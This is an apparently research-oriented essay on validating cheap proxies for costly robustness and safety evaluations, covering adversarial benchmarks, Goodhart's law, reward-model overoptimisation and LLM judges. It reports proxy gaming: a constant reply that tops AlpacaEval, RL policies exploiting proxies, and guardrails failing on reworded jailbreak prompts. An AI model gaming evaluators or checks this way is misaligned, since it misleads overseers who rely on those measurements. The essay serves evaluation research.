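In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 models in RobustBench's main ranking, which covers attacks on CIFAR-10 images that change each pixel by at most 8/255. None of the models was published after 2024. The top model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, almost 16 points above the best of the 25 defences from 2020. It correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

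The top model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that filters small variations out of a network's internal signals after training. The paper includes an adaptive attack aimed at the filter, and much of the improvement survived. But that test used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the top model.

### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

Some researchers have tried to measure robustness without attacking the classifier at all. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early score of this kind, CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It estimates how far an image must change before its label can change:

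distance = (score of the predicted class − score of another class) / L

Here L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the two scores can change near the image. If the difference is 6 and can shrink by at most 3 per unit of change, then no change smaller than 2 units can reverse the order of the two classes. Finding the true L for a large network is impractical, so CLEVER measures the gradient at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to estimate its largest value. Weng and colleagues supported the score partly by showing that it agreed well with the size of the changes strong attacks needed.

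Goodfellow objected that gradient masking can make CLEVER fail as easily as it makes an attack fail. For example, an undefended classifier could round each pixel value to one of 255 levels before classifying the image. The images would look the same, and the classifier would be as vulnerable as before. But its output would now change in tiny jumps and stay flat between them, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would sample only the flat regions, so it would treat the output as constant and rate the classifier as extremely robust.

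CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions that jump, but it does cover functions that replace each jump with a very steep ramp, which has nearly the same effect. Goodfellow was more concerned that CLEVER can fail silently, because rounding errors can flatten the gradient without anyone intending it.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image and can therefore calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. They tried this on a large network with two masking steps: reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. Masking did not inflate the score. For the most likely wrong class, the average was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with compression. They added that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores instead of probabilities, which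 avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients.

The reply works when the evaluator knows about the masking, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. It doesn't provide a general way to detect unnoticed masking, which an outside evaluator comparing other people's defences is much more likely to face than a designer testing a single network.

### GREAT Score

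Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, made the case for a newer attack-free measurement largely through rank agreement with RobustBench. GREAT Score needs neither gradients nor real photographs:

1. An image generator produces 500 images of known classes.
2. The classifier labels each image once and gives its confidence in every class.
3. For each image, the evaluator subtracts the highest confidence in a wrong class from the confidence in the right class. If the result is negative, the image scores zero.
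4. The evaluator averages the results and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25.

Li and colleagues compared the score with RobustBench on 17 CIFAR-10 models, using a limit on the overall size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. GREAT Score was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same generated images. The Spearman correlations were:

| Comparison | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
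|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The individual scores in the paper give 0.62 instead of 0.66 for the first comparison. The calibrated 0.90 matches the published scores, but it depends on how the calibration works. Classifiers convert raw scores into confidences using a number called a temperature, which makes the confidences more or less extreme. Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001. They kept the one that maximised the Spearman correlation between GREAT Score and the size of the changes that another attack, CW, needed to fool the models.

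The calibrated score therefore still requires running the CW attack on the models first, and the calibration explicitly selects for agreement between rankings. The headline result of 0.90 comes from the same 17 models. This isn't completely circular, because the calibration used CW results rather than the RobustBench ranking, and CW itself has a correlation of only about 0.75 with RobustBench, calculated from the published figures. But 0.90 is probably higher than an evaluator should expect on new models. Even without allowing for the selection, a panel of 17 gives a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.97.

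Li and colleagues also left out models with zero robust accuracy, and the remaining 17 had robust accuracies between 66% and 82%. A high coefficient on this panel is therefore weak evidence that GREAT Score would detect a defence that only appears to work. It may not, because multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 makes the classifier more confident, which can raise its GREAT Score without changing its labels or the smallest change to an image that alters them. Li and colleagues describe the score as a certified lower bound on robustness, but it can exceed the true value for a sufficiently overconfident classifier.

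On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Spearman correlation was 0.8 on only five models.

Developers of other attack-free scores rely on similar evidence. *RDI* (2025) measures how tightly a network groups images of the same class compared with the distances between classes. It takes about a thirtieth as long as a PGD attack, and its developers justify it by its correlation with attack success across six or seven networks per dataset. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a Kendall's tau of at least 0.81 between RDI and AutoAttack, but on only ten models.

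### Is AutoAttack the right reference?

The evidence so far concerns cases where AutoAttack is too weak, but critics have also argued that it is unrealistically strong. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), changes of 8/255 are so conspicuous that simple detection programs, and even people, can spot nearly all the altered images. Other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. The paper also argues that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images don't carry over well to larger images, where alterations seem even easier to detect.

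If attackers have to avoid detection, a defence that does well under AutoAttack may not be the best choice. Croce and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warn that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use.

The reference ranking also depends on choices that have little to do with the defences. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 images with two different limits on how much each image could be changed, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Rankings based on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000. When they ran AutoAttack on generated images instead of the usual CIFAR-10 test images, the correlation with RobustBench fell to 0.73. Li and colleagues conclude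 that GREAT Score and AutoAttack are complementary and needn't match perfectly. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using agreement with RobustBench to validate GREAT Score.

Changing the type of attack can matter more than changing its strength. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A high rank correlation with AutoAttack therefore supports choosing a defence against the small pixel changes that AutoAttack makes, but not against an attacker who can also rotate the image or change its colours.

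## When developers optimise for the proxy

A developer who tests a defence with a weak attack and keeps whichever version scores best may end up with a defence that stops only that attack. Gradient masking can arise this way unintentionally. Other proxies carry a similar risk. Models on a validation panel usually predate the proxy, but developers can fit later models to it.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much a proxy's agreement with the costly evaluation falls depends on whether developers only choose among existing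 models or train new ones, and on how large the proxy's errors can become.

### Choosing among existing models

Write a model's proxy score as M = G + ξ, where G is its true safety and ξ is an error that doesn't depend on G. If both are normally distributed across models, a model with proxy score m has an expected true safety of:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)]

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula for scores that rate chatbot replies, but it works equally well for models. The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from real differences in safety, and it equals ρ², the squared correlation between M and G. When proxy scores and true safety are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, a model with a proxy score of z has an expected true safety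 of ρz.

The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.94, the model with the highest proxy score has an expected true safety of 0.94 × 2.51 = 2.36 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect measurement would give 2.51, so the proxy's errors reduce the expected gain by 0.15 standard deviations, or 6%.

| Number of candidates | Perfect measurement | Correlation 0.94 | Correlation 0.5 |
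|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.36 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.05 | 1.62 |

Beyer and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for direct prompting, which is equivalent to a Pearson correlation of 0.945 if the scores are normally distributed.

Under these assumptions, choosing by proxy always helps, even with a mediocre proxy, and it helps more when there are more candidates. But the proxy is worse at ranking the leading models than at ranking all of them. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.94 among all models falls to 0.75 among the top 10% on the proxy and to 0.65 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation tends to zero as the selected fraction shrinks, though extremely slowly.

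### When a few errors are enormous

Errors can also be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high proxy score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an unusually safe model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required proxy score far enough brings expected true quality back down to the average for unselected models. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, expected true quality keeps rising instead.

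This barely changes a rank coefficient. If one in 100 models in the population from the previous calculation is replaced with a model that gets a near-perfect proxy score through a flaw in the test, whatever its true safety, the Spearman correlation falls by only about 0.02. But a group of 100 candidates now has a 63% chance of including at least one such model, one of which will rank first on the proxy. The expected true safety of the chosen model drops from 2.36 to 0.86. An evaluator who validated the proxy on 33 models from this population would have a 72% chance of seeing no such model.

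El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. If the proxy's correlation with the true goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 36% at 0.94. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a true goal with a maximum value, and the rule comes from an approximation for small errors, so they are warnings rather than thresholds to apply.

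El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The proxy was the user's satisfaction as calculated by a model that underestimated how addictive the content was. The true score was satisfaction calculated with the correct level of addictiveness, and its correlation with the proxy was 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They call the simulation very simplified and don't present it as compelling evidence about real systems.

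To see whether real proxies have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are language models that score replies by how much people are expected to like them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers caution that errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice, and that future reward models may behave differently.

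A jailbreak success rate lies between 0% and 100%, which rules out the most extreme mathematical cases, where the error is infinite. The error can still cover almost the whole scale, as it did for the image defence that ranked best under APGD-CE.

### Why training is riskier than choosing

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

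- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for noise, as in the best-of-100 calculation.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relation no longer holds.
- Causal: someone's intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's manipulates the proxy, such as a company that wants a good position on a leaderboard.

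A validation panel mainly measures regressional error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind to deal with, since an evaluator can correct for it statistically by treating extreme scores with more suspicion. It compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Choosing among the models on a panel is interpolation, but training can produce a model unlike any of them, and no coefficient calculated on the panel can show how large the proxy's error will be for that model.

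Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study proxy optimisation in systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary, unoptimised policy encounters. One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained only to raise the average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

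The same thing happened in all five test environments. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Ordinary policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, kept close to ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
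| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows that developers can still benefit from a proxy if they limit how far training moves the policy. These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best limit, which they needed the true reward to find.

They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With r for the correlation under the ordinary policy, and both gains in standard deviations:

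true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves from the ordinary one. It grows rapidly when training makes rare situations common. If the new policy reaches situations the ordinary policy never encounters, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The same algebra applies to choosing the best of N models, for which χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1. With 100 candidates, χ² is about 49. If the proxy scores are normal and r is 0.94, the guaranteed gain is only 0.12 standard deviations. The much higher figure of 2.36 depended on the errors being normal too. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is negative, so the correlation alone isn't enough to rule out that the chosen model is worse than average.

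### Reward models

Chatbot developers routinely optimise a proxy during training. They train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers had often noticed that too much of this training makes replies worse, but measuring the effect with human judges was expensive.

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by replacing the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on pairs of replies to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised chatbot replies against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself.

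The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The gains in gold score closely followed two formulas, in which α and β depend on the proxy:

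- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

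Regressional error can't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus normal noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects are mainly responsible, because optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger chatbot didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiment can't show what happens when optimisation exploits errors that both models share.

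Later studies found similar curves under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of human judgement. Correcting for the length of replies, a common way to stop models from scoring higher by writing more, didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

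Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a developer learns about them only through pairwise comparisons. The improvement in true reward can then be no more than:

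σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this upper limit stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

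Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of three sizes. The law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in results. Their theory doesn't cover jailbreak proxies, but a jailbreak proxy validated against few reference results can probably also be optimised only a little before its errors start to matter.

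### Search systems that use the judge

Reward-model studies measure how the true score changes under optimisation. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured how rank agreement changes, using 75 search systems from a 2024 TREC competition. The proxy was UMBRELA, a program that asks a language model how relevant a passage is to a query, and the reference evaluation was human judgments.

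Upadhyay and colleagues had already compared the two and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness", where a run is one system's set of results. Their case is reasonable. The queries were new, so the language model could not have seen the answers in training, and letting people refine its judgments did not improve the agreement. The tau is also close to the 0.897 that Parry and colleagues found after replacing one group of human assessors with another.

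Clarke and Dietz broadly reproduced the result, but pointed out that it was partly due to systems that were easy to recognise as poor. Without the bottom 15, tau was 0.84. Among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, it was only 0.51, which means the proxy put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

They then simulated a future in which every developer uses UMBRELA as a component. They sorted the passages each system had found by UMBRELA's relevance labels, then scored the new rankings once with those labels and once with the human ones.

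| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, based on UMBRELA's judgments, but between 0.68 and 0.72 based on human judgments.

The negative tau for the top five systems is the most striking result but also the weakest evidence, because five systems make only ten pairs. A tau of −0.40 means that the proxy reversed seven of them, and a random ranking would do at least that badly 24% of the time. Human assessors had also judged only 27 queries, so the reference ranking of the leading systems is uncertain. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before any optimisation. The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 is better evidence,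 though part of it may be range restriction, because sorting by the same labels makes systems more alike.

Re-ranking also consistently improved the systems according to the human judgments. For a real competition entry, Clarke's team used a language model to re-rank a baseline system's results. This moved the system from seventh to third place under UMBRELA and from ninth to fourth under human assessment. Optimising for the proxy can therefore improve systems while making the proxy worse at distinguishing between them, which might satisfy a developer but would not satisfy someone who has to choose between the systems.

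The team submitted another entry designed to exploit automatic evaluation. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment. They built it with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, which suggests that keeping the exact evaluator secret would not be enough protection.

This kind of bias can appear even when nobody tries to exploit the judge. Balog and colleagues compared ordinary search systems, most of them based on language models, with six "oracle" rankings built from human relevance labels. One oracle was as good as the labels allowed, and the others contained deliberate errors. The three larger judge models ordered the oracles fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 on queries from 2019 and 0.87 on queries from 2020. Across all 14 systems, tau fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. On the 2019 queries, one judge scored the best language-model system above the best oracle (0.947 against 0.864),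 although the system scored well below that oracle on human judgments (0.747 against 0.892).

The oracles also had an unfair advantage in this experiment, because their rankings came from the same labels that the researchers then used as the human score. The low tau partly reflects comparing systems fitted to people's judgments with systems that happen to resemble the machine judge.

Ian Soboroff of NIST argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both require deciding whether a document is relevant. Whatever supplies the answer key gets a perfect score by definition, so no system can measurably outperform it. If a language model writes the key, a search system that judges relevance better than that model will lose points wherever the two differ. The objection also applies to human keys, but search systems are meant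 to serve people, so human judgment is a more sensible ceiling.

If a developer filters replies with the same judge model that a jailbreak evaluation uses, the filter removes every reply the judge would flag, and the measured attack success rate falls to zero. Harmful replies that the judge wrongly classifies as harmless still get through. If the reference evaluation uses the same judge, it will also record zero, and the two evaluations will agree perfectly.

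### A constant reply at the top of the leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a cheap substitute for asking people which chatbot they prefer. A language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins, corrected for the length of its answers. Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote for the better of two answers, can take weeks or months to collect enough votes for a new model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) give low cost and high Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena as reasons why AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks are popular.

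Zheng and colleagues submitted a program that gives the same reply to every instruction. The reply answers nothing, so they assume human judges would never prefer it. On one automatic benchmark, the program's length-corrected win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also beat the best model on two others, by 83.0 to 82.6 and by 9.55 to 8.96. The researchers developed the reply without using the benchmarks' own instructions, so keeping the test questions private would not have prevented these scores.

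Finding such a reply took deliberate effort, because constant replies that merely recommended themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. Anyone reading the successful reply would also notice at once that something was wrong. The researchers worry more about a developer who exploits the same weakness in answers that look normal.

The earlier correlations with Chatbot Arena were correct, but they came from models that tried to answer the questions. Adding the constant reply to the panel might not have lowered them enough to raise much suspicion. If a benchmark ranks 100 models perfectly but puts one worthless model ahead of them all, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is still 0.94 and its Kendall's tau is 0.96, even though choosing the benchmark's top model gives the largest possible selection regret.

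### Guardrails on new prompts

Guardrail models read a prompt and decide whether to block it before it reaches the main model. Their developers may train on the public collections of jailbreaks that evaluators use, or on similar material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly placed harmful requests in a professional setting, such as business or research. The table gives the share of correct decisions for the nine guardrails with separate results.

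| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Rank, public | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 1 | 5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 2 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 3 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 4 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 5 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 6 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 7 | 6 |
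| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 8 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 9 | 8 |

The rankings on the public and new prompts are almost unrelated. Their Spearman correlation is 0.10, and only 19 of the 36 pairs are in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.06. A buyer who chose the leader on the public prompts would have had a selection regret of 17 points on the new prompts.

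Young considers overfitting to public benchmarks a likely cause, but acknowledges that the results can't prove the guardrails were trained on those benchmarks. A simpler explanation for part of the disagreement is that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with about ten of the new ones. A guardrail that blocks very little therefore gets credit for many harmless prompts in the public set but almost none in the new set. Ranking the guardrails by their accuracy on harmful prompts alone raises the Spearman correlation with the new prompts from 0.10 to 0.60. The 0.60 is slightly too high because the harmful prompts include the new ones, and it is very uncertain because there are only nine guardrails.

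The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Qwen3Guard blocked roughly 90% of the harmful public prompts but made the right decision on only a third of the new ones. Some of the gap may come from debatable labels. One new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information), which many people would consider a legitimate question. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they may be harder than an average attack.

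### Jailbreak proxies

None of these experiments trained a model to score low on a jailbreak proxy and then remeasured how well the proxy ranks models. The closest test used checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues trained with circuit breakers. Direct prompting still tracked the ensemble well on those checkpoints, but circuit breakers are a general defence, and nobody selected the checkpoints for refusing plain requests.

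Direct prompting is probably one of the easier proxies to optimise. A developer can collect plain harmful requests, train the model to refuse them and check the result within minutes. Developers may do this in good faith, since a model ought to refuse such requests. But the training may protect some developers' models against disguised requests more than others', and the proxy's ranking would then depend on who had trained hardest on plain requests.

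Even training that works as intended would eventually make the proxy useless for ranking, because every model would end up at the floor.

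## How to validate a proxy and keep it valid

An evaluator can check a proxy for most of these weaknesses before relying on it, but the checks need more reference results than a single rank coefficient does. A thorough validation has eight steps:

1. Name the decision that the proxy will inform. Rank agreement can't support a release threshold or measure a safeguard's effect, so either purpose requires a plan for estimating levels. For choosing a model, the most useful result is selection regret.
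2. Write down what will count as success before running either evaluation. An evaluator who decides afterwards can usually find a flattering coefficient or a reason to drop an awkward model.
3. Choose a panel that resembles the models the proxy will have to rank. A panel that runs from very weak to very strong models exaggerates how well the proxy separates similar candidates.
4. Include models with filters and models with special safety training. Leaving out just five of 25 defences made the reported accuracies of image classifiers look like an excellent proxy.
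5. Repeat the reference evaluation on part of the panel with other requests and another judge. This gives the noise ceiling, and a coefficient above it suggests that the two evaluations share errors.
6. Report the coefficient with a confidence interval, then report it again for the top models and within each developer's family. A proxy that only separates careful developers from careless ones will fail the check within families.
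7. Compare the proxy with a trivial baseline, such as ranking the models by size. Two measurements can agree because both track capability.
8. Freeze the proxy and test it on models and attacks set aside at the start. Otherwise the evaluator may have fitted it to the panel.

Choices like these have a large effect on agreement scores. When Perlitz and colleagues compared capability benchmarks using arbitrary choices of models, reference benchmark and metric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.31. Combining several reference benchmarks lowered it to 0.23, and using more models, drawn at random, lowered it to 0.20. Following all their recommendations lowered it to 0.10. The jailbreak equivalent of a combined benchmark would be a reference evaluation that uses several sets of requests, attacks and judges.

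### Criteria and baselines

*RehearsalBench* fixed most of its criteria on 29 October 2026, before running the benchmark. It required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 with the ranking on real changes, and at least 0.4 after leaving out any one model or data source. The benchmark met these criteria easily. The paper added one more criterion after the benchmark results were known and marked it as a late addition.

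They also required the 95% interval to lie above zero, which is a weak test. The interval passed with a lower end of 0.50, but if that were the true correlation, the benchmark would put about one in three pairs of models in the wrong order.

A high rank correlation may be no better than a random baseline. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a suite of benchmarks chosen from a pool of 44 evaluation units for their popularity, stability and ability to separate models. The chosen suite had a Kendall's tau of 0.769 with the full pool, but suites drawn at random averaged 0.782. The chosen suite had other advantages, but rank agreement was not a reason to prefer it to a random one.

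Capability benchmarks correlate with one another even when they test different things. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median Spearman correlation among 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. A new capability proxy with a correlation of 0.7 therefore does only about as well as a typical benchmark from a different category.

Searching through many candidate proxies makes this problem worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 with some other benchmark. They warn that some of the surprising matches reflect which models happened to have both scores. If an evaluator compared 131 proxies with the reference evaluation on ten models, and the proxies were unrelated to it and to one another, the best one would still typically reach an absolute correlation of about 0.8. An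 evaluator who tries many proxies therefore needs to confirm the best one on models that weren't used in the search.

### Held-out models

Testing a proxy on new models is informative only if those models could plausibly expose a failure. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened 15 capability benchmarks to about 35% of their questions and tested the result on three models they hadn't used to choose the questions. These models' ranks changed by an average of one place. But the three were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their average scores on the full benchmarks were 4%, 31% and 47%. Almost any test would have put them in the right order, and the models used to choose the questions included close relatives of all three.

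Zhu and colleagues tested the AI-built substitutes for programming benchmarks more strictly, counting a tie on the substitute as an error if the reference evaluation separated the two models. Under that rule, a safety proxy on which every strong model scores zero would not look accurate.

Evaluators should also keep at least one kind of attack out of the reference evaluation until the proxy is final. If they choose the proxy's requests and settings by comparing it with one set of attacks, it will agree with that set partly because it was tuned to do so.

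### Screening 30 models in two stages

An evaluator who doesn't fully trust a proxy can still use it to screen every model, then run the costly evaluation on the finalists and a random sample of the rejected models. The random sample is needed because the finalists' results can show whether poor models passed the screen, but not whether good ones were rejected.

Suppose there are 30 models, the proxy costs $100 per model and the costly evaluation costs $20,000. These prices are invented.

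| Models that get the costly evaluation | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All 30, with no proxy | $600,000 |
| 5 finalists | $103,000 |
| 5 finalists and 5 of the 25 rejected models | $203,000 |
| 5 finalists and 10 of the 25 rejected models | $303,000 |

Call a rejected model misjudged if the costly evaluation would rank it as safer than every finalist. The chance that the sample includes at least one misjudged model depends on how many there are:

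| Misjudged models among the 25 | Sample of 5 | Sample of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 71% | 94% |
| 10 | 94% | more than 99% |

A small sample can detect a proxy that fails often but will usually miss a single error. If none of the five sampled models is misjudged, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than ten of the 25 are. If the sample is ten models and none is misjudged, the limit is five. Even finding no errors in the sample doesn't justify releasing the other rejected models without testing them.

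The ten tested models aren't a random sample of all 30, so the evaluator should weight their results. Each finalist counts once, and each sampled reject counts five times because it represents five rejected models. If strong attacks succeed on 20% of requests for the average finalist and 55% for the average sampled reject, the estimated average for all 30 models is (5 × 20 + 25 × 55)/30, or about 49%. An unweighted average of the ten would give 37.5%.

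### Correcting the level with a few costly results

Evaluators can also use results from the costly evaluation to correct the proxy's score levels. The simplest method is regression calibration, in which the evaluator fits a line or curve to models that have both proxy and reference scores, then uses it to predict the reference score of a model that has only a proxy score. Bowyer and colleagues fit their regressions to between 15 and 50 earlier models, and their methods work poorly with very few. The prediction also assumes that the new model follows the same curve as the old ones, which was not true in Zhang and colleagues' test on stronger models.

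Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that needs no assumption about how good the proxy is. Let Ŷ be the cheap result for an item and Y the costly one. The evaluator has both for n randomly chosen items and only the cheap result for another N. The estimate of the average costly result is:

(1/N) × ΣŶ + (1/n) × Σ(Y − Ŷ)

The first sum covers the N items with only a proxy result, and the second covers the n items with results from both the proxy and the full evaluation. The second term estimates the proxy's average error and removes it.

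For example, a judge model assesses 3,200 replies from one AI model, and experts label 200 of them, chosen at random. Among those 200, the judge flags 26 replies as harmful (13%) and the experts flag 36 (18%), with 22 flagged by both. The judge flags 12% of the other 3,000. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%, with a 95% margin of 4.3 points. The experts' labels alone would give 18% with a margin of 5.3 points. To match the smaller margin without the judge, the experts would have to label about 310 replies, so using the judge saves roughly 110 expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes comparing automatic metrics by this kind of saving.

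Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out the assumptions:

- The items with costly results are a random sample of the population that the evaluator wants to describe.
- Nobody used those same costly results to build the proxy.
- The information that the proxy needs is available for every item.

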